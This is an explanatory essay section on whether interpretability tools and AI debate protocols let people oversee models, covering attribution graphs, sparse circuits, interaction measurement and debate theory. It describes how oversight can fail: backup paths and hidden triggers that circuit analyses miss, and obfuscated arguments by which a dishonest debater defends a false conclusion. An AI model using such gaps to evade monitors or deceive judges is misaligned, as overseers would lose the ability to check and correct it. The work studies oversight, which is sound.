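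Fan-in can be very large in a language model. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) treats what each head brings from each token as a separate connection. If a model has 32 heads per layer and the text has 100 tokens, then in every attention layer the model adds up the inputs from $32\times100+1=3{,}201$ connections to the last token. The extra connection carries forward the token's own earlier state.

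Inputs that are added together can still interact if the node has a threshold. For example, a feature might become active only when its inputs total more than 10, with six inputs contributing 2 each. The total of 12 activates the feature, but removing any one input lowers the total to 10 and switches it off, so all six interact. To understand the effect of one input, a reader needs only the total of the other five, which they can treat as a single chunk. Interaction order is therefore the most inputs a reader might have to consider at once, and they may need to consider fewer.

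*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell which inputs interact by sorting the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums separate contributions. The method runs the model on a normal prompt and on an altered one that calls for a different answer, then copies activity from one run into the other, one connection at a time. Putting altered activity into the normal run breaks an AND gate but not an OR gate, because another input is enough to keep the OR gate working. Putting normal activity into the altered run restores an OR gate but not an AND gate. Connections that matter in both tests belong to ADDER gates.

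They found that AND gates often join different functions that are all necessary, while OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function. Most circuit-finding methods rely on the test that misses backups. An overseer reading one of the resulting circuits might think that disabling one path would stop a behaviour, when a backup path would keep it going.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

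An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which other features, and which influenced the output, on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old Anthropic model.

They first built a replacement model. Besides attention, a language model has layers of neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of these layers using features that are easier to describe, with only a few active at a time. The largest versions had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. The small model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.

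This isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt the team adds correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They also freeze attention by recording how much each token attended to every other token and holding those amounts fixed. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

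With attention frozen, one feature's influence on another is its activity $a_s$ multiplied by a fixed weight $w_{s\to t}$. The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

The feature is active if the total passes its threshold. Each influence becomes an edge in the graph, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

The team then prunes the graph, removing nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. Their default settings cut nodes about 10-fold and edges about 500-fold, while reducing the explained behaviour by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. They pruned one graph to four sizes and scored how much of the nodes' input each version accounted for.

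| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, they group similar features by hand into supernodes. One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". Three active features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered here, so the team merged them. The simplified diagram has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features for that word's first letter to a feature that promotes "DAG". The diagram therefore has four variables, the three letters and the answer, and a reader could also follow the letters one by one.

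The graph for 36 + 59 shows how a model can build a complicated relation from simple steps. One path computes the last digit, 5, and another computes the approximate sum, near 92. Together they give 95. A feature that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold can't be active for every pair of numbers with a given sum and no other pairs. If it were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore has intermediate features for narrower cases, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

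When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit that pattern. Still, each main step combines two or three things, although the answer depends on four digits. If models segmented everything this way, premise 2 would be false.

### What freezing attention leaves out

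Attribution graphs can't show whether models combine features only by addition, because the method makes the edges additive. In the original model, how much one token attends to another depends on products of pairs of features, one from each token. With about 100 active features at each token, there are $100\times100=10{,}000$ possible pairs. A graph with frozen attention leaves out these interactions, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

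An attribution graph can omit the most important part of an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered the options (a) 1776, (b) 1945 and (c) 1865. The graph traced the answer B mainly to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team later found features that seem to mark correct answers, and concluded that the model's choice depends on attention. They say their graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

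This gap can affect safety. The "refuse and redirect" feature described earlier interferes with multiple-choice answers by changing how much attention the model gives to right and wrong options. A graph with frozen attention would leave out that interaction, so an overseer reading it would see only effects that add together.

A graph also describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare their approach to approximating a curve near a single point, which becomes less accurate further from that point. When they changed features in both the frozen model and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore better for tracing one answer than for understanding how that answer would change.

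Error nodes can hide an explanation completely. In one test, researchers gave the model a request, written in scrambled letters, for a program that steals passwords, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. An overseer would probably care more about unusual prompts like this one than about acronyms.

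### Circuits small enough to check completely

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by training models that were simpler from the start. They forced most of each model's weights, the learned numbers that set the strength of its connections, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 weights was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code, then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks.

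In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

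We can count the variables at each step using Halford and colleagues' rules, which include the result and leave out anything constant.

| Step | What the model combines | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a quotation mark | Signals for single and double marks, with the same sign | 3 |
| Identify its kind | The same two signals, with opposite signs | 3 |
| Decide how much to attend to it | The detector's activity (what the last token looks for is constant) | 2 |
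| Copy the signal | The amount of attention multiplied by the kind of mark | 3 |
| Choose the closing mark | The copied signal | 2 |

No step needs more than three variables. Strictly speaking, a token's share of attention also depends on the other tokens, because the shares add up to one, but the opening mark stands out enough on these prompts that a reader can ignore this. In the copying step, two inputs interact. Freezing attention would have turned this interaction into an addition and hidden the detector's role.

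Another circuit, with only 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Every token feeds into the average, so the fan-in is large, but the next step uses only the average. The researchers understood the circuit well enough to predict that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, because extra tokens would dilute the average. The model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

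These examples show that some behaviours have explanations well within the relational limit, but not that most do. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time. The circuits in their weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, but they call weight-sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have begun training sparse models to stand in for existing ordinary ones, which might get around these problems, but the results are preliminary.

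Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could capture when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe what those tokens had in common. They then restored the weight only at tokens that fit the description. If the description is good, this recovers most of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little.

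In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed on text that the language model had not seen. The figure was 9.6% in another sparse model, and 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. These figures don't measure interaction order, because the remaining weights may have longer descriptions or ones that the language model failed to find. But they suggest that the neat circuits are not typical of everything in a sparse model, let alone an ordinary one.

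### How compact ordinary models are

For ordinary models, the measured size of an explanation depends on what counts as a part and how much of the output the explanation has to reproduce. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that circuits made of single neurons can be about as small as circuits made of extracted features. Researchers therefore may not need a replacement model to get a small circuit, though a small circuit of neurons can still be hard to describe.

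Kervadec and colleagues measured how many connections ten ordinary models needed to reproduce their predictions. They started from the output and repeatedly added the connection that seemed most important. About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token. About 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability the model spread over possible next tokens, and going beyond 60% took about ten times as many. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million connections when it processes a 100-token text, so 0.1% is about 5,000.

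The same researchers think that the later connections mostly add separate contributions, because each extra share of the probability required a steady proportional increase in the number of connections. If they are right, a reader could consider much of the circuit one part at a time. But this pattern is indirect evidence, and they didn't test which connections interact.

*Sparse or Dense?* (2026), an earlier paper with the same corresponding author, found no evidence that sparse computation is pervasive in language models, whereas the later paper concludes that it is. Both conclusions concern the size of explanations, which can look small or large depending on whether an explanation has to recover only the most likely token or the probabilities of all possible tokens. An overseer may need all the probabilities, because a dangerous answer that a model gives once in a thousand attempts usually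 won't be its most likely answer.

### Interactions that researchers have measured

Some researchers measure interactions directly by hiding parts of the input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "I am a green hand means that I am a", where the words "green" and "hand" together make the model more likely to continue with "beginner". Suppose the model's score for "beginner" is 5 with both words present, 1 with either word alone, and 0 with neither (the numbers are invented). The interaction is

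$$5-1-1+0=3.$$

This is the same difference of differences that people had to find in the bar graphs about cake.

Checking every possible group of words would take far too long for ordinary texts. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, developed a faster method that assumes only a few groups matter. It hides different combinations of words or sentences, records the output, and fits a formula with one term for each important group:

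$$\text{output}\approx\sum_S c_S\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is $-1$ if item $i$ is present and $+1$ if it is hidden, and $c_S$ is the strength of the term for group $S$. A group's interaction order is the number of items in it. If the six refusal features were words, the odd-number rule would be a single term of order six.

Kang and colleagues say that the order is usually less than five. In the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the method found an interaction between "never" and "fails". In a text of 128 sentences, it identified the three sentences needed to answer a question as the most important group of three. Their most complex example is a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, got this wrong 92.1% of the time. The method found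 a fourth-order interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever".

Four words and an answer make five variables, and in the bar-graph experiment people's accuracy fell sharply at four-way interactions. But this interaction is easy to understand if the four words are treated as one chunk, because they are typical of the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned the original too well. People may therefore be able to understand a result even when its interaction order is four or five.

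These findings are only weak evidence against large interactions. The researchers used a setting that roughly limits the order to five, so the method could have found few larger ones. In the set with the 128-sentence text, no question required more than three sentences to answer. The findings also concern words and sentences in the input, while an overseer needs to understand features inside a model.

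The usual measure of fit can also miss rare combinations. Suppose an output rises by 1 when one word is present, and separately by 1 when six other words are all present. If each word is hidden half the time at random, all six appear in only one case in 64. A formula that ignored the six-way interaction would still explain about 94% of the variation in the output. A hidden trigger that made a model misbehave would be this kind of rare combination, so a high score wouldn't rule one out.

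Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that large interactions usually come with smaller ones. They took groups of words that were among the most important, removed one word, and checked whether the remaining group was also among the most important. In a test on film reviews and image captions, this was true more than 80% of the time on average. An overseer can therefore start with single words and pairs and still be roughly right. The odd-number rule would be an exception, because it has no smaller interactions to start from.

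They also switched off different combinations of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, and measured how well it answered history questions. Interactions among heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the effect in the last three layers than in the first three. When the team chose which heads to remove, considering interactions preserved more accuracy than treating each head separately. An explanation that only adds up the effects of individual heads therefore misses part of how the model works. The breakdown shows how much of the effect came from interactions, but not how many heads took part in each one.

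An explanation can contain many interactions even if each one is small. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that researchers typically extract 50 to 150 interactions from each prompt. The interactions' effects are additive, so a reader can consider them one at a time. Finding out what a single word does is harder if it appears in 20 interactions, with different words in each.

It isn't clear how useful such lists are to people. Kang and colleagues compared their groups with sentences that people had marked as relevant, but the marks didn't show how those sentences combine. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticises the comparison for this reason. The teams behind both methods also say that interactions are slow or difficult to interpret by hand.

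Premise 2 therefore remains open. Most interactions measured so far involve few parts, but the methods were poorly suited to finding larger ones, and none of these studies measured how many internal features interact to produce a safety-relevant behaviour. One safety-relevant behaviour that depends on a large interaction would be enough to make the premise true, so an average over everyday prompts couldn't refute it.

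### Supernodes as chunks

Readers of an attribution graph need supernodes whatever the interaction order, because nobody can use hundreds of nodes at once. A supernode is a conceptual chunk, and as with other chunks, its label may hide differences that matter.

In research on addition, for example, Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 37 + 58. The team made several such mistakes even though they could check every addition problem, and they expected labelling to be much harder for dozens of slightly different refusal features. They also say that grouping features by hand is laborious and probably loses information. In 2025 they tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough.

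Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process in *ADAG*. For each feature, their software calculates which words in the prompt activated it and which possible next words it made more or less likely. The software then groups features that are similar in both respects, and language models describe each group. To score a description, another language model uses it to predict the group's measured effects.

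Language models and an expert each described eight groups of features from a graph about the capital of Texas. The models' descriptions matched the words that activated a group about as well as the expert's did (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78), and matched the group's effect on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the software chose the best of their 20 attempts by the same score. The scores measure how well a description fits the group as a whole, not whether the features belong together.

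The team checked the groupings separately by measuring whether the features in a group play similar roles, whether a few huge groups dominate, and how often two features in the same group have opposite effects on every output considered. With 64 groups, their method put almost no such opposites together, while three standard grouping methods did so for 10% to 23% of pairs. This check is useful because a label like "safety" would be badly misleading if half the features behind it made a harmful answer more likely.

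Researchers can also switch a group off or double its activity to see the effect. Arora and colleagues did this with a prompt in which a rushed user has five pills left over and can't remember which to take next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes advised taking them all, and 28% of its answers were harmful without any intervention.

| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, activity doubled |
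|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

Switching off the "pills safety redirect" group made harmful answers far more common, as its label suggests. The "medication safety deflection" group has the opposite effect, so an overseer who trusted its label might strengthen it to make the model safer and would probably get more harmful answers.

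The "unsafe pill advice framing" group is harder to interpret, because switching it off and doubling it both increased harmful answers. Its effect may depend on other groups, or its members may do different things. Each figure comes from only 50 answers, and changes this large sometimes made the model incoherent, so the results may not reflect how the group normally works.

To find differences among a group's members, a researcher has to change some of them and leave the others alone. Even the group of 13 neurons has $2^{13}-2=8{,}190$ ways to do this, but testing each neuron and each pair would take only $13+78=91$ interventions. Those tests would reveal neurons that work against each other and pairs that interact, but they would miss interactions that appear only when three or more neurons change together. Such interactions should be uncommon if neurons follow the pattern that Butler and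 colleagues found among words.

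## How debate reduces what a judge must decide

A capable AI system might be able to predict which neurons in a large group interact, but a researcher would need a way to check its answer. Debate is meant to provide one. A second AI system looks for mistakes in the first system's answer, and a person only has to decide a point on which the two disagree.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the debate game as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The game has five rules.

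1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss.

Papers on debate usually call the two systems Alice and Bob. Nobody assigns them a side, so they can give the same answer. A debater needs to find only one flaw in the opponent's argument to win, even if the opponent has made good points.

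For example, Alice and Bob might debate where to go on holiday, with Alice arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh beaches, prices and temperatures, because Alice has staked the whole debate on the passport. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because she would have given up on Alaska.

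The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and training should make both systems more honest. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as something to test by experiment.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With Alice's help, this program can answer more questions than it could alone, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku.

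Bob's replies extend this further. Suppose Alice makes one statement $x$ about a question $q$, and Bob makes one reply $y$. Alice can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that there is some statement the judge $H$ will accept whatever Bob replies. In the holiday example, $x$ is Alice's destination and $y$ is Bob's. With 1,000 possible destinations, the judge compares only two, and can rely on Bob to have picked the strongest rival.

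| Statements in the debate | What the judge checks | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question itself | P |
| One | Alice's evidence | NP |
| Two | Alice's evidence and Bob's reply | $\Sigma_2$P |
| A number that grows with the question | The end of a long exchange | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the full calculation takes exponentially many steps. For any problem in this class, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. The judge can therefore settle a question whose full argument is far too long to read.

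The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. It also limits the judge's time rather than the number of variables the judge can relate. A fast program could evaluate a formula with 1,000 interacting variables in a single step, which no person could do. So the theorem doesn't show that a person could decide the last step of the debate.

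### Halving a thousand steps

For some arguments, though, the last step is simple. One example is the odd-number refusal rule with 1,000 features instead of six. Alice says the number of active features is odd for a certain request, and Bob says it is even. Alice's only mistake is counting feature 613 as active when it isn't.

The rules require Alice to say whether the count is odd or even after the first 500 features. If Bob agrees, their disagreement must come from the other 500, and if not, from the first 500. Alice then does the same at the middle of the disputed half, and they repeat this until one feature is left.

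| Exchange | Alice gives the count after feature | Bob | Features still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Agrees | 501–1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | Disagrees | 501–750 |
| 3 | 625 | Disagrees | 501–625 |
| 4 | 563 | Agrees | 564–625 |
| 5 | 594 | Agrees | 595–625 |
| 6 | 610 | Agrees | 611–625 |
| 7 | 618 | Disagrees | 611–618 |
| 8 | 614 | Disagrees | 611–614 |
| 9 | 612 | Agrees | 613–614 |
| 10 | 613 | Disagrees | 613 |

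Alice and Bob now agree on the count after feature 612 and disagree on it after feature 613. The judge looks at feature 613, sees that it is inactive, and rules for Bob. This decision relates only three things, as does each step of the running tally. Ten exchanges are enough for any argument of up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ steps, and 20 for a million.

If Alice had been right, Bob would have had to dispute a correct count, and the halving would have ended at a step where he was wrong. The judge can therefore reach a reliable verdict after looking at one feature in 1,000, but only if Bob can find any mistake Alice makes. The verdict covers only this request. The judge still doesn't understand the rule, so a question about a different request would need another debate.

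Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the prime numbers below a very large number. Alice gives a total for the whole range and for half of it, Bob says which half is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

### What each split has to preserve

Halving works for the odd-or-even count because each step depends on only a few variables and splitting the count loses no information. The count after feature 500 is the only information from the first half needed to complete the second. Debate can fail when an argument lacks either property.

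It is easy to make each step of an ordinary computer calculation depend on few variables. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues consider a calculation built from logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob gives the location of a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads the location, the gate's output and its two inputs. For a calculation with $s$ gates, this is $\log_2 s+3$ bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 gates. The judge uses the location only to find the gate, and so has to relate just the other three bits.

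Human judgement is harder to divide. In the theory of debate, asking a person one question usually counts as one step, however complicated the question is. Whether a request is dangerous might depend on six interacting features. If the debaters can't break that question down further, the judge still has to evaluate the relation that was too complex to begin with.

Irving and colleagues discuss a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. In theory such a judge is still powerful, but they think real people judging this way may make more mistakes.

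They also doubt that a debate can always combine different pieces of evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but when they interact, a verdict on one part may not settle anything.

Chance events are another difficulty. Suppose Alice has to simulate 1,000 coin tosses and reports 1,000 heads. Any single toss can land heads, so Bob has no faulty step to point to, although the result as a whole is almost impossible.

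A split can also separate two claims that contradict each other. For example, Alice might argue that a model should have answered a question about medicine doses. She claims that the user is a qualified nurse, because they know a lot about hospital routine. She also claims that the user is 14 and asking for a school project, because they mention homework. Each claim is plausible on its own, but they can't both be true. If the rules make Bob choose one claim to dispute and he chooses the first, the judge will see only the evidence that the user is a nurse. The judge never considers the two claims together, and so misses a contradiction that would take very little relational reasoning to notice.

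*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a repair called cross-examination. Whenever Alice makes a statement, the system saves a copy of her as she was at that moment. Bob can question the copy later, and it has no record of which claim the debate has moved on to. If Bob asks it how old the user is, an answer of 35 contradicts the school project and 14 contradicts the nursing job. Bob can quote either answer to the judge.

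Their rules also let a debater dispute whether the sub-claims together support the conclusion. The judge must then assess the lost relation, which becomes more complex as sub-claims are added. With two sub-claims and a conclusion it has three variables, and with five sub-claims it has six.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that an honest debater wins more often when its opponent has to commit to a claim in advance. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest AI debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit beforehand, and 74.4% of the time if it didn't.

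### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination exposes a debater whose statements conflict. It doesn't help when one debater argues consistently for a conclusion that both debaters know is false, but neither can find the flaw in the argument. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Alice claims that it has no factors, and gives two sub-claims: it has no prime factor below some number $X$, and none above $X$. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but would have to find a factor to say which.

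Bob could give each sub-claim a 50% chance of being true. A judge who treated them as independent would then put the chance that both are true at 25%, when it is actually zero. Barnes and Christiano therefore asked debaters for the probability of each claim given the earlier ones. Bob can then give the first claim a 50% chance, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. This preserves the relation between the claims, but Bob still can't tell which one to dispute.

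Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they were using. They also give a recipe from formal logic for defending a false conclusion F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Splitting both claims again in a similar way gives four claims, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one of them is false.

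An honest argument can look almost identical. Suppose it has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and each is 99.9% likely to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

Almost any step the judge inspects will be correct, but the argument probably contains a mistake. For a 1,000-step argument to have a 95% chance of being entirely right, each step would have to be about 99.995% reliable, and few human judgements are that reliable. Random checks don't help much. If one of the 1,000 steps is wrong, checking ten at random will miss it 99% of the time.

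The debate fails because Bob can't say where to look, even if every step is trivial for the judge, so this failure has nothing to do with the limit of four variables. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

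### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring an argument that the debaters can search completely. One debater writes out every step in a form that a person could check. The other reads all the steps and either accepts the argument or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

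The name "doubly-efficient" refers to limits on both the debaters' work and the judge's. An honest debater can win against any opponent with only a little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice finds the existing studies, leaves out those with clear flaws, analyses the rest and records a reason for every decision. For one excluded study, Alice says there is a 75% chance a person would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

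The protocol also deals with the 1,000 heads. For each chance event, Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part. The result is random if either of them chose at random, so Alice can't dictate how the coins land.

Small errors in the stated probabilities could still add up over a long argument. The guarantee therefore requires that if every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K$ points. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, so the method saves little work if the conclusion is very sensitive to these errors. Even with $K=1$, the judge would need around 20 million ratings of the disputed step under the constants in the published protocol. The proof only requires that this number not grow with the length of the argument, so a practical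 version could probably use far fewer.

People still have to judge whether a single study has a clear flaw. This is a much smaller task than judging the whole analysis, but it may not be simple. For example, a high dropout rate might matter only if the study was small and the groups had different grades at the start. Those three factors and the verdict already make four variables.

The main restriction is that Alice must be able to write out an argument that a person could check from start to finish. An AI system may reach a correct answer by a short argument that people can't follow, while the version they could follow is too long to write.

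### Putting probabilities on the pieces

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues again split an argument into parts, but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes/no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into a few sub-claims.
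3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim on which Bob's estimate seems wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that sub-claim.
5. In the last round, a person judges one small claim, and the score depends on how far Bob's estimate was from the verdict.

Alice also scores in earlier rounds if Bob's new estimates conflict with the previous one in the direction she predicted. The possible rewards grow each round, so Bob can't gain by giving false estimates early and correcting them later.

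Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true and that they can't all be true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by ten percentage points. If Alice does this again in the next round, the estimate will be off by only about one point. Alice gains very little from hiding the flaw, and Bob only has to report his uncertainty honestly.

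An honest Alice is guaranteed a positive expected score, whatever Bob does, if she knows the answers to the sub-claims and has a stable way of dividing the question. For any dishonest strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average score low without needing vastly more computation. Training both systems to win should therefore lead Alice to answer most questions correctly.

Under these rules, Bob does much of the relational reasoning that a judge would find hard. Six sub-claims, like the six refusal features, have 64 combinations of answers, and Bob needs a probability for each combination. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ sub-claims. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims, 32,768 for five and over a billion for ten, so Alice can use only a few sub-claims at a time.

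Stability means that small errors in the sub-claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. A division is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. The conclusion is wrong only if we are wrong about at least ten of those 40. If the ten errors are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so $\rho=4$.

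An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps is far less stable. One wrong step chosen at random overturns it, although each step has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the wrong one, so $\rho=1{,}000$. Halving the argument doesn't help, because each split has $\rho=2$, and over ten levels these multiply to 1,024. Training would need about that many debates to give a useful signal, or roughly as many as there are steps. The odd-or-even count is just as fragile, because a mistake about any one feature reverses the answer. That count was easy to debate by halving only because Bob knew where the mistake was.

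If Alice has only unstable arguments, this protocol rejects them even when they are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people should distrust a conclusion that holds only if many imprecise judgements are exactly right. For mathematical claims, which are often fragile in this way, they suggest that the debaters write proofs a computer can check. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

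### Newer protocols and criticism

Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol that works for each question separately. Alice divides a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the conclusion combines them, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

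For example, Alice might say that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim when most of them don't. By the same arithmetic as in the drug example, Bob then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a paper that Alice is wrong about. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50, so he can object that the argument is too sensitive.

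If the debate goes through three levels like the two-thirds example, Bob catches a false claim in at least one debate in $4^3=64$. With 99 papers or sub-claims at each level, a complete search would cover $99^3=970{,}299$ possibilities. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts without assuming anything about how they reach them.

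A person must also be able to confirm that the sub-claims determine the conclusion. This is easy for a majority vote, because someone can count 99 papers one at a time. If each paper's weight depended on several others, the limit on relational reasoning would affect the person checking the split into sub-claims, before the debate narrowed to a single paper.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether a second debater is necessary. They point out that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They designed protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a person who checks a small sample of the judgements behind it. One set of protocols requires that the answer would stay the same even if a certain share of those judgements were wrong. If that share is 1%, the person must make on the order of 100 checks, multiplied by factors that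 depend on the protocol. An answer that depends on every step in a chain of 1,000 doesn't qualify, and it doesn't qualify for prover-estimator debate either.

Most earlier theory also assumed that debaters already know the judge's standards. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied systems that have to learn those standards from verdicts. They found problems that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposing debaters can't learn at all.

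They also found that, for some problems, each wrong verdict in a debate causes several further mistakes, so the system's error rate never falls as low as the rate of wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the error rate can fall to about the rate of wrong labels. If people often misjudge steps that involve four or five interacting variables, even a small share of such steps could therefore spoil the training.

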